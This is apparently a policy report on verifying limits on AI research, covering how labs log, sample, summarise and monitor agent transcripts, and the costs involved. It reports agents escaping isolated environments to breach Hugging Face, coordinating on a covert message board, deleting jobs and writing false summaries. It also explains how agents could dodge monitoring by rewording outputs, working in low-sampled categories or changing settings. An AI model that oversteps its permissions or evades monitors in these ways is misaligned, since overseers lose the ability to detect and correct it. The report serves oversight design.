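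The formula assumes that the checker recognises every false record it draws. If it recognises only a share *d*, *p* × *d* replaces *p*. This share can be very low when a model reads transcripts for bad conduct. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, reports figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on an incident involving Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. A monitor flagged around 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. Anthropic also found that its new reasoning-based monitors would have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. With *p* at 0.1%, a checker that recognises half of all violations needs 6,000 draws for a 95% chance of a hit, and one that recognises 1% needs 300,000.

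Sampling can't find a record that never entered the pool, however many records are drawn. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the monitoring of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the traffic due for monitoring between May and July 2026 may have gone unreviewed. An agent could postpone monitoring indefinitely by not handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they found.

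### Single incidents

Sampling works well for finding violations spread over many records. If only one session broke the rules, a random sample of 0.2% of sessions, however many that is, has a 99.8% chance of missing it.

Larger incidents are easier to notice, but a sample may not be enough to explain them. Suppose 1,200 sessions take part, about the number of agents in the Hugging Face incident. The sample has a 91% chance (1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰) of containing at least one of them, but on average it would contain only 2.4. Two or three transcripts might reveal that the agents shared a message board, but they probably wouldn't show who set it up or how the others found it.

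Finding no bad sessions in a sample is also weak evidence that there were none. If there were 1,500 bad sessions, a 0.2% sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A reviewer who finds none can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that there were at most about 1,500, whether the lab ran a million sessions or a billion.

These chances change if the lab samples single requests instead of whole sessions. Each request contains the conversation so far, so a monitor that reads one late request sees most of the session, except for anything the harness has compacted. A 20-hour session with a turn every 40 seconds makes 1,800 requests, and a 0.2% sample has a 97% chance of including at least one. For a session of 100 turns, the chance is 18%. The chances are higher because the monitor reads more text. The requests in a 100-turn session add up to about 50 times the length of its transcript,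 so reading 0.2% of them takes as long as reading 10% of the log.

If an orchestrator and its 79 sub-agents each have a transcript, sampling 0.2% of transcripts individually gives a 15% chance of picking at least one of the 80, but usually only one. Sampling 0.2% of whole families of agents gives only a 0.2% chance of picking this family, but yields all 80 transcripts. A lab that has kept every transcript can sample individually and fetch the rest of the family after a hit.

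### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers events up to 15 July and describes how the company reviews its own staff's use of its models. The rates in the table come from a passage that thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One monitor reads only what the model wrote (the completion), and a newer one also reads the prompt.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
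|---|---|---|
| Completions with reasoning, from the most common harnesses | Completion | All |
| Other completions with reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion | 5% |
| Possibly impactful tool calls, from the most common coding harnesses | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, not consistently |

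The newer monitor also reads everything the completion-only monitor flags. These are review rates, not retention rates. Anthropic does not monitor some non-coding use but still logs most of it.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" happened in the part of the traffic where the 0.2% rate applied. Diario TI also places the incidents from cyber evaluations in that part of the traffic.

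Anthropic has since described four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during such evaluations. The incidents involved only seven runs, each with a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours. Sampling 0.2% of whole runs would have had a 1.4% chance of picking even one of the seven. If Anthropic instead sampled 0.2% of requests, and the agents made one every 40 seconds, even the shortest run had a more than 80% chance of having at least one request sampled, though the monitor would still have had to recognise the problem.

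Anthropic's first search of its stored transcripts found three of the incidents. Staff found the fourth in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It dated from January, so a lab that deleted its logs after six months would have lost it. The later scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as severe. If the company had kept only 0.2% of its transcripts, it would probably have missed all four.

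The rates may already be out of date. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a 31 August post, the company has expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report in their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Diario TI reports that the reviewers pointed to areas of reduced coverage and simple ways to turn the monitoring off.

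### Reading more where the risk is higher

Unequal sampling rates make sense because violations are far more common in some kinds of work than in others. ai.rud.is describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times, with internet access and without the models' usual safeguards. The model acted against real targets in ten runs. A random sample of 31 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten.

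Suppose the lab can review 1% of the reference deployment's turns, or 648,000 a day. Suppose also that the 5% of turns that change training code or start large jobs contain 80% of all violations. Reviewing 1% of every kind of turn catches 1% of the violations. If the lab instead devotes nine-tenths of its reviews to the risky turns, it reviews 18% of them and about 0.1% of the rest, and catches 14% of the violations.

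That gain depends on agents not adapting. An agent that knows the categories can do its forbidden work in the low-risk one, where its chance of getting caught is a tenth of what it would be if every category were sampled at the same rate. Anthropic concedes in its report that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring. thezvi argues that every output, however harmless it looks, should have some chance of being randomly reviewed.

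He also objects to the exclusion of steps that involve no tool call. Those steps could matter a great deal for a limit on AI research, because an agent can work out an idea without calling a tool. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues studied, work labelled as coming up with a solution took about 22,000 tokens, or roughly nine outputs. A random sample of 0.2% of outputs would have had less than a 2% chance of including any of the nine.

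A lab that samples records at different rates should log the rate that applied to each one. One violation found in traffic reviewed at 0.2% suggests about 500 violations in that traffic, while one found at 25% suggests about four.

### Making the choice checkable

A Verifier needs to know that the Prover didn't pick a flattering sample. Baker and colleagues propose storing only the records whose hash falls in a set range, such as the lowest 0.2% of possible values. A hash behaves like a random number, so this range would keep about one record in 500. A Verifier that holds all the hashes can see which records the Prover should have kept and ask for any of them.

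The rule fails if the Prover knows the range before it commits to the hashes. Adding one space to a record gives it a new hash, which falls outside the range 499 times in 500. A Prover could therefore keep an unwanted record out of the sample with almost no effort, and an agent that can run a hash function could do the same by rewording its own output. An agent that knows in advance which sessions the lab will keep can also behave well only in those.

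The draw therefore has to come after the agent has acted and the Prover has committed. One way to arrange this is:

1. The Prover sends the Verifier a Merkle root covering the latest records.
2. The two parties produce a combined random number, by the method that Cankaya and colleagues use for packet headers.
3. Software hashes each record's hash together with the combined number. If the result falls in the range, the Prover keeps the record.
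4. The Prover deletes the rest.

The Prover has to keep every record until the draw. With a draw every minute, that is 360 MB for the reference deployment, and with a daily draw it is 0.52 TB, which fits on one disk. A longer wait gives staff more time to notice an incident and stop the deletion.

A Verifier that receives only one root a minute can't see the individual hashes. The Prover could send all 45,000 hashes each minute, which adds up to 0.76 TB a year. Alternatively, the combined number could select positions in the tree, as long as the Prover declares the number of records along with the root. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, this would select about 90 turns a minute.

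Agents must also be unable to change the system that selects the sample. In a test of part of Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026, a METR researcher found that changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) greatly reduced the chance that a monitor would see the traffic, according to Diario TI.

### Savings in storage and in review

Sampling saves much more on reading logs than on storing them. The table compares the yearly cost of keeping two years of the reference deployment's logs in AWS's standard tier with the cost of having a model read each new token once. For reading, we assume that an accelerator reads 10,000 tokens a second and costs $17,520 a year.

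| Share kept or read | Storage | Reading by a model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | $2.6 million |
| 25% | $25,000 | $660,000 |
| 5% | $5,000 | $130,000 |
| 0.2% | $200 | $5,300 |

Having a model read every record would add about 20% to the agents' $13 million computing bill, compared with 0.8% for storing them all. A person would need about ten hours to read a 200,000-token session, so reading even 0.2% of the deployment's sessions would occupy some 1,600 people for eight hours every day. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 sessions a week, which automated filters choose.

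Retention sampling saves at most $100,000 a year on transcripts, and the discarded ones can't be reviewed later. Anthropic needed to review old transcripts after a software flag had switched off its biological-weapons filters for outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the flag also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had a model re-read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. ai.rud.is reports that 62 of these did not come from deliberate safety testing, and that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If the company had kept only a random 0.2% of the transcripts, there would have been an 88% chance of keeping none of the 62.

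In another case, Anthropic wasn't logging the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. One of the agent's sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without records.

Retention sampling makes more sense for activations, memory snapshots and traffic between servers, but the sample has to be very small. Even 0.2% of the reference deployment's activations would be 520 TB a day, a thousand times the volume of its transcripts.

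## Summarised logs: what is saved and what is lost

A summarised log keeps a little about every session, unlike sampling, which keeps everything about a few. How much of the evidence it preserves depends on how the lab produces the summary.

### Four kinds of summary

An example session of 500 turns, each 2,000 tokens long, contains a million tokens, or 4 MB. An agent in the reference deployment would need about five and a half hours to produce it.

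*Extracted fields* are facts that a program copies out of the transcript by fixed rules, without using a model. For each tool call, the program might record the time, the tool, the target (such as a file or web address) and the result (such as an error code). With one call per turn and an assumed 200 bytes per call, the session's log shrinks to 100 kB.

A *handoff summary* is the condensed context that an agent writes for itself during a compaction. If compaction happens every 200,000 tokens and each summary is 4,000 tokens long, the session leaves four summaries totalling 64 kB. The summaries don't cover the last 200,000 tokens, because the session ends before the next compaction.

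A *separate account* is written by another model that reads the session afterwards. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses such accounts to look for misuse by customers whose agents operate a computer. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens. It then summarises those summaries together, usually for one customer at a time. A 500-token account takes up 2 kB. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses a stricter format for coding agents, with separate fields for the goal, the context explored, the edits and the overall path. Its instructions tell the model to describe only observable actions and not to guess at the agent's reasoning.

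*Grouped statistics* describe many sessions at once. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built an early example, Clio, to study how people use Anthropic's chatbot without staff having to read the conversations. A model briefly describes each conversation, software groups similar descriptions, and a model then writes a title and summary for each group. If 100,000 sessions fell into 1,000 groups, each with a 200-token title and summary, this text would total 800 kB, or 8 bytes per session.

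The last column of the table assumes that every session in the reference deployment is a million tokens long.

| What the lab keeps | Size per session | Share of the transcript | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 4 MB | all | 190 TB |
| Extracted fields | 100 kB | 1/40 | 4.7 TB |
| Handoff summaries | 64 kB | about 1/60 | 3 TB |
| Separate account | 2 kB | 1/2,000 | 95 GB |
| Grouped statistics | 8 bytes | 1/500,000 | 0.4 GB |

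### The cost of summarising one session

A model has to read all 4 MB of the transcript before it can write a 2 kB account. At 10,000 tokens a second on an accelerator that costs $2 an hour, reading a million tokens takes 100 seconds. The costs for this one session are:

- Storing the transcript for two years in AWS's standard tier: 0.22 cents
- Storing it for two years in Deep Archive: 0.01 cents
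- Having a model read it once: 5.6 cents

Replacing the transcript with a separate summary costs about 25 times as much as it saves. Reading the transcript once to write the summary costs as much as storing it in the standard tier for 50 years. If the lab paid an outside supplier an assumed $1 per million tokens, that reading would cost as much as about 900 years of storage.

Summarising short chats also costs more than it saves in storage. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about 0.05 cents each. Storing a 25 kB conversation for two years costs about a thirty-fifth as much.

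The other kinds of summary avoid most of this cost. Extracting fields needs no accelerator, and an agent writes its handoff summaries whether or not anyone logs them. If a lab already uses a model to read every session for monitoring, that model can also write an account, which adds only 500 output tokens. The account is then nearly free, but the storage it could save is still worth only a fifth of a cent.

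### What summaries omit and invent

Researchers have studied handoff summaries most closely, because a bad one can make the agent fail its task. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced such failures in coding and web research tasks, using two open models with 9 and 36 billion parameters. In roughly 90% of the failures, the summary had left out something the agent later needed. One agent had three candidate answers and had partly verified one. Its summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to the correct answer it had dropped.

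Chen and colleagues explain that a summariser has to predict what the agent will need without seeing its future steps. Summarising for investigators is harder, because their questions may come two years later and concern something nobody thought important at the time. Omissions are also hard to spot, because leaving something out doesn't make the summary contradict the transcript.

Summaries can also contain things that never happened. In other cases Chen and colleagues describe, one summary changed the name of a person the agent had identified, and another turned a request to edit one file into an instruction to edit all of them. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a similar problem in Claude Code. When a command timed out, its partial output went into the handoff summary as a confirmed result, and later sessions relied on it. An investigator who had only the summary would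 conclude that the experiment had finished.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, measured how much of a summary has no source. They split 667 handoff summaries, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, into 26,881 entries, and a second model judged whether a tool output or an earlier summary supported each entry. It found no support for 17.9% of them, which Min and Chen treat as an upper bound because the judge tends to be too strict. The unsupported share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, but 67.7% for lists of remaining work. Most compaction prompts in agent tools ask for decisions or next steps, so the model fills those sections with its own plans.

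In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the agent's summary. They made the agents more reliable by deleting unsupported entries before the agents saw them. Deleting these entries would damage a log meant for checking a limit on research, because many of them are plans and decisions that an investigator would want to see, provided the log marked them as the model's own ideas.

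Some false entries concern what an agent may do. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions*, Chu (2026) tested small open models on artificial office and coding tasks with a known list of permissions. In the main test on new tasks, 1.2% to 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction that did not exist, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained a permission the agent did not have. In one example, the summary recorded a man's approval of a change but not that he had withdrawn it two steps later. The true rates could be higher, because the AI readers that confirmed these cases read only summaries that a simple filter had flagged.

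Chu also cites OpenAI's report that it flagged 2.15% of the handoff summaries from one model's training and 0.27% from another's because they contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. A separate red-teaming study that Chu cites found that a misaligned coding agent could put made-up facts into its summaries because nobody monitored them. A lab that kept only handoff summaries would rely on each agent's own account of its conduct.

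Separate accounts have done better in the few published tests. Sumers and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff compared accounts of computer-use sessions with the originals and found 96% accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. These shares include accounts with minor errors, and the company was testing its own system. The reference deployment produces the equivalent of 130,000 sessions a day, each a million tokens long. If 4% of its accounts were also too inaccurate, about 5,200 a day could mislead a reader.

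Models that reason before answering may not summarise logs more faithfully. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compared 28 models and found that reasoning made summaries more complete and concise but no more faithful to the source. One model's faithfulness score fell from 95.3% to 93.9% when it reasoned first. The study tested models such as GPT-5, and newer ones may do better.

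### Transect: labels tied to their source

The UK AI Security Institute's Transect, released in October 2026, is an open-source tool that makes model-written descriptions of long runs easier to check. It arranges a run on a timeline and links each label to the turns it describes, so a reviewer who doubts a label can open the text behind it. Its *structural scanners* extract recorded facts, such as compactions and messages from the human operator, without using a model. Its *judged scanners* ask a model to sort the agent's work into categories the analyst has defined.

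Pilditch and colleagues warn that analysing transcripts with a model gives the analyst a great deal of discretion, which threatens the reproducibility of the results even if each choice is defensible. The analyst chooses the model, the wording of the categories, the amount of text that gets one label, and the statistics to run afterwards. Transect therefore stores the category definitions and the judges' individual answers with the results, and Pilditch and colleagues advise analysts to settle the categories before comparing runs.

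Under an agreement that limits research, the Prover might have this discretion. It could leave out a category for prohibited experiments, so that they end up under "debugging". Transect's built-in scanners always let the model answer "none of the above", which helps, but the model can still pick the wrong category.

To demonstrate the tool on the 13-million-token paper-writing run, Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label the research activity in each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs five times. All five labels matched for 81.7% of the outputs. This agreement measures the model's consistency, and checking its accuracy would require labels from human experts.

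Only two of the 580 outputs received the label for forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the labelling may have hidden them, because each output could have only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. This is a serious limitation for a Verifier, who often wants to establish that some kind of research did not take place.

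Transect's default settings also leave out some of the evidence. The built-in scanner that divides a run into phases receives at most 300 characters of each message and 300 of the reasoning, whereas a 500-token turn contains about 2,000 characters. Another built-in scanner labels sub-agents by the instructions they received, not by what they did. A sub-agent told to survey the literature would get the same label even if it spent its whole run training a model. An experimental setting adds extracts from the sub-agent's work.

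### Checking a summary against its source

To make an analysis reproducible, Pilditch and colleagues recommend keeping the source transcripts, settings, code and stored results. Anyone can then reload the stored labels without running a model again. Rerunning the judges may produce different labels, and matching labels may only mean that the software reused saved answers.

Once the lab deletes the transcript, nobody can check the summary, even if the Verifier holds hashes of both. If a summary doesn't mention a prohibited experiment, the Verifier can't tell whether the experiment never happened or the summariser left it out.

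Even with the transcript, a Verifier can't check a summary by rerunning the summariser and comparing hashes, because two accurate summaries of the same session will usually have different text. The lab could make the summariser reproduce its text exactly by recording the same details it would need to replay an agent's turn. A matching hash would then confirm which model wrote the summary, but not that the summary is accurate.

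A better method is for each statement in the summary to cite the turn it comes from, along with that turn's hash. Ten citations add 320 bytes of hashes to a 2 kB summary. To catch invented statements, the Verifier can request the turn behind any statement it doubts, check that turn against the Merkle root it already holds, and read 8 kB instead of 4 MB. To catch omissions, it can also draw turns at random and check whether the summary omits anything important in them. When a summary suggests misuse, Anthropic's reviewers similarly read the interactions it cites and a random sample of others, according to Sumers and colleagues.

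The citations are useful only while the lab keeps the original turns. It could keep just the cited turns in full, which would take 80 kB for ten turns, or a fiftieth of the transcript. But the summariser would have selected those turns, so the lab could no longer check what it left out.

An agent might also try to mislead the summariser by writing text aimed at it. Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact prompt secret for this reason. A Verifier would need to inspect the prompt, but the Prover's agents must not have access to it.

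### Finding sessions and sharing less

Summaries work well as an index to transcripts that the lab still has. Several hundred summaries fit into one model's context, so the model can look for patterns that no single session reveals. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a click farm, where each request to click a button looks like ordinary website testing. A banned research project split into small experiments for a hundred agents might be just as hard to recognise from any one transcript. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio found this kind of abuse in a network of accounts that generated search-engine keywords on the same topic, although none of the conversations broke the rules individually.

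Investigators may have to use model-written accounts. METR (2026) had about 1,300 very long transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and had to "heavily delegate" its analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". It still had the original reasoning of the agents under investigation, so it could check doubtful accounts against it.

An index can miss sessions, so a lab should also be able to search the full text. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues treat its results as leads to investigate. They add that Clio is no use for proving that a behaviour is absent or for finding a single extreme case.

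Summaries can also let a lab share information that is less sensitive than its transcripts. Clio instructs its models to leave out private details, discards groups with too few users or conversations, and has a model check the remaining descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues found no groups with private information in an audit of 5,000 conversations, but they offer no formal guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from this type of output. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it also turns off the minimum group size and the final check, because it needs to identify the accounts responsible. A Verifier looking for one forbidden project would want the same detail.

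Summaries of individual sessions reveal more than grouped statistics, and Anthropic applies the same access restrictions to them as to the original text. A lab would have even more reason to restrict summaries of its research, because a 500-token description of a new training method might be all a competitor needs. Counts of sessions by topic reveal much less. The Prover could send those counts regularly, and the Verifier could ask for a summary, or for the turns it cites, when the counts changed in a way the Prover couldn't explain.

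## What it costs to read the logs and investigate an incident

A count of sessions or a summary can point a Verifier to a suspicious stretch of text, but a person or model still has to read it. People can read only a tiny part of the text the reference deployment produces, so models have to do most of the reading.

### The bill for reading everything once

The reference deployment adds 1.5 million tokens a second to its transcripts, or about 47 trillion a year. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, having a model read each new token once would cost $47 million a year. Keeping two years of logs in AWS's standard tier costs about $100,000 a year, so the reading would cost about 470 times as much as the storage.

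The price depends on the model and on who runs it. Public prices range from roughly $0.10 per million tokens for a small model to $5 or more for a large one. The first row below uses the earlier assumption that a $2-an-hour accelerator reads 10,000 tokens a second, which suits a fairly small model.

| Who does the reading | Price per million tokens | Cost per year | Multiple of the storage bill |
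|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own accelerators | $0.06 | $2.6 million | 26 |
| A supplier's small model | $0.10 | $4.7 million | 47 |
| A supplier's mid-priced model | $1 | $47 million | 470 |
| A supplier's large model | $5 | $237 million | 2,400 |

A lab reading its own logs would pay close to the amount in the first row, but an outside reviewer who buys from a supplier would pay much more.

Cheaper models also miss more. According to Diario TI (2026), OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more violations than those built on two smaller versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI says it tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol, which explains part of the gap. It hasn't published the detection rates, so outsiders can't work out what each extra violation costs to find.

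Reading each token once is also the minimum. A monitor that reads only the newest turn might see a command that deletes files but not the request that authorised it. OpenAI therefore gives its reviewer the same context the agent had when it acted, which means paying for the same text repeatedly. The next table shows the effect on sessions of 100 turns, which last about 67 minutes. Suppliers often charge about a tenth of the normal price for text that the model has read recently, because their servers can reuse stored results. The last column applies that discount.

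| When the monitor reads the whole session so far | Tokens read per token logged | Cost at $1 per million | With the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 | $47 million | $47 million |
| Every 30 minutes and at the end | 2.35 | $111 million | $54 million |
| After every turn | 50.5 | $2.4 billion | $281 million |

Servers usually keep those stored results for only a short time, so checks half an hour apart may not get the discount. A lab can often get about half off by sending the work in bulk and waiting until the next day, but the results will come too late to stop an agent.

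### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a way to limit this cost. OpenAI's monitoring system runs cheap checks on a lot of traffic and passes only suspicious cases to more expensive checks. "Misalignment" here includes deceiving people, acting without authorisation and manipulating an evaluation. NDTV Profit (2026) and Diario TI describe the system as having four layers, numbered from 0.

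*Layer 0* consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes internally. The simplest probes multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. On the illustrative model used earlier, with 100 layers of 10,000 values, a simple probe on every layer would take about 2 million operations per token. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token, so the probes add almost no computation.

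Probes that read a model's activations have to run while the model runs, since no lab can store all the activations. Saving one 4-byte score per turn would add only 95 GB a year to the log. If investigators later wanted to try a new probe, they would have to recompute the activations.

OpenAI sets its probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if that produces false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag to the next layer, because it is still testing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. Finding three real problems in this sample would suggest that the probes had missed about 60 in total.

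Suppose the probes flagged 2% of a lab's traffic. If the reviewer read that traffic and a random 5% of the rest, it would read 6.9% of the total, and the cost of reading would fall from $47 million to $3.3 million. Most of the $3.3 million would be spent on the random sample.

But OpenAI doesn't apply this layer to frontier reinforcement learning runs or to internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Both go straight to Layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which may mean that the probes would raise too many false alarms on this traffic. The reference deployment's agents do the same kind of work as internal Codex agents, so a lab that copied OpenAI's design would still pay to have a model read all of these agents' text.

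*Layer 1* is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For the two kinds of traffic that skip the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and at every compaction. A "turn" here lasts until the agent hands control back to the user, so it can include hundreds of the short turns counted in this report. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent in the reference deployment would make 45 tool calls in that time.

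*Layer 2* is an agent that investigates what the reviewer flags. It can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read the monitored agent's transcripts from before a compaction, and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need intervention and another for behaviour worth studying.

A detailed investigation costs far more per session than a review, but few sessions need one. If the reviewer flagged one session in 1,000, about the rate at Anthropic, the reference deployment would produce 650 cases a day. If each case required 2 million tokens at $5 per million, each investigation would cost $10, and the total would be $2.4 million a year. At one session in 100, the total would be $24 million a year, so the rate of false alarms matters as much as the price of the model.

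*Layer 3* covers sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. This protects against agents that fake tool outputs, but the lab has to keep the extra records. Even if every agent in the reference deployment opened one network connection a second, and each connection left a 100-byte log entry, the log would take up 95 TB a year, half as much as the transcripts.

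All of this happens in the background, so training doesn't wait for an investigation to finish. OpenAI also leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags the model. It found in earlier work that models penalised for incriminating reasoning could learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct, which would make the logs less useful as evidence.

### The overhead of live classifiers

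Most published measurements of the cost of live checks come from classifiers that block misuse by customers. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's early "constitutional classifiers", which check whether a model's output breaks the company's rules, added about 23% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic later cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share it flags. For the reference deployment, that would reduce the cost from $3 million to $130,000 a year.

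A light first check might save less when a lab is enforcing a limit on AI research. Such a check works well when harmless traffic looks different from harmful traffic, but permitted and prohibited machine-learning experiments can use the same code and vocabulary. If the check sent a quarter of the text on for closer reading, the lab would save at most three-quarters of the cost of reading everything closely.

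Agents may also learn to avoid the checks. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both put activation probes to practical use, but that neither company's work covers models that learn in training to evade them. They designed their probes to catch customers asking for dangerous help, who can't directly change the model's internal activity.

### Coverage

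The reading bill is calculated for a monitor that receives all the traffic. METR and Redwood Research tested monitoring coverage at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA reports that they estimated the monitoring system was set up to cover only 75% to 94% of the traffic from the company's own use of agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. In a deployment the size of the reference one, the remaining 6% to 25% would be 3 to 12 trillion tokens a year that no monitor was set up to read.

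The same test found the gaps in Codex monitoring mentioned earlier. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still working on one of the fixes. METR first reported that all of them were complete, then corrected this on 29 October. Neither group has checked the fixes.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices with access to its code, documents and some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Even with that access, their estimate of coverage spans 19 percentage points. A Verifier would need a more exact figure, and could get one by comparing the number of tokens the model servers produced with the number the monitors read.

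The estimate describes the system as it was on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal Codex traffic.

### Alerts and the people who answer them

A high-priority alert usually reaches OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. In September, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

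That speed depends on someone being available. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping alerts on at all hours for all work. Only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at night. Most other traffic triggers alerts only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned them off for internal Codex use. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the hours in a week, so an incident that begins at a random time has about a 76% chance of starting outside working hours. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

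Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs. To cover holidays and illness, a lab would need about five people. At the earlier figure of $400,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year, 20 times the storage bill. Srikumar and Nguyen warn that many cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, and cite a burnout rate of 71% among analysts.

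Few cases need to reach people if the automated layers work well. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor checked tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts for human review, or about seven a day. Many came from deliberate tests. The monitor raised no alerts at its highest level, but that is weak evidence of good behaviour because its coverage was incomplete.

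### The records behind the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had to reconstruct the break-in at Hugging Face afterwards because its misalignment monitors weren't running in the cyber evaluations where it began. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. No outside group has published a check of that result. OpenAI also uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors, so it may have improved them using this same incident.

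An alert doesn't help much if responders misjudge it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using a software repository as an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

The company connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, by matching exact strings of text. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, in which it also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

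METR and Redwood Research then examined how the agents had behaved. Their main records were:

- about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' reasoning
- a copy of the message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files
- interviews with nine OpenAI researchers

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the evaluation itself contributed to the incident. METR found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and about 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the scorer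 worked.

The first transcripts that METR received were a poor basis for these findings. OpenAI had picked about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, but they contained only about 30% of the attack activity. A simple search for the message board's address found 1,196 transcripts, which together with the first set covered over 90% of the activity on the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, each with a transcript of 10 million tokens, a text search of all the transcripts would cost $6 at $5 a terabyte, and having a model read them once would cost $300,000 at $1 per million tokens.

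METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free, during six days at the company's offices. Storing 1,300 transcripts of 10 million tokens each for two years would cost about $29. Most of the reading was done in twelve searches, in each of which a model checked every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as tampering with records.

Speed was also a constraint. OpenAI at first limited METR to 40 million tokens a minute, less than half the 90 million a minute that the reference deployment writes. It later raised the limit to 400 million. If the transcripts are the assumed length, the twelve searches would take 65 hours at the lower limit and 6.5 hours at the higher one.

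METR did most of this reading with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. A Verifier that had to rely on the Prover's model would face the same problem. To use its own model instead, it would need enough accelerators inside the secure facility to read at this speed.

### What each design would have preserved

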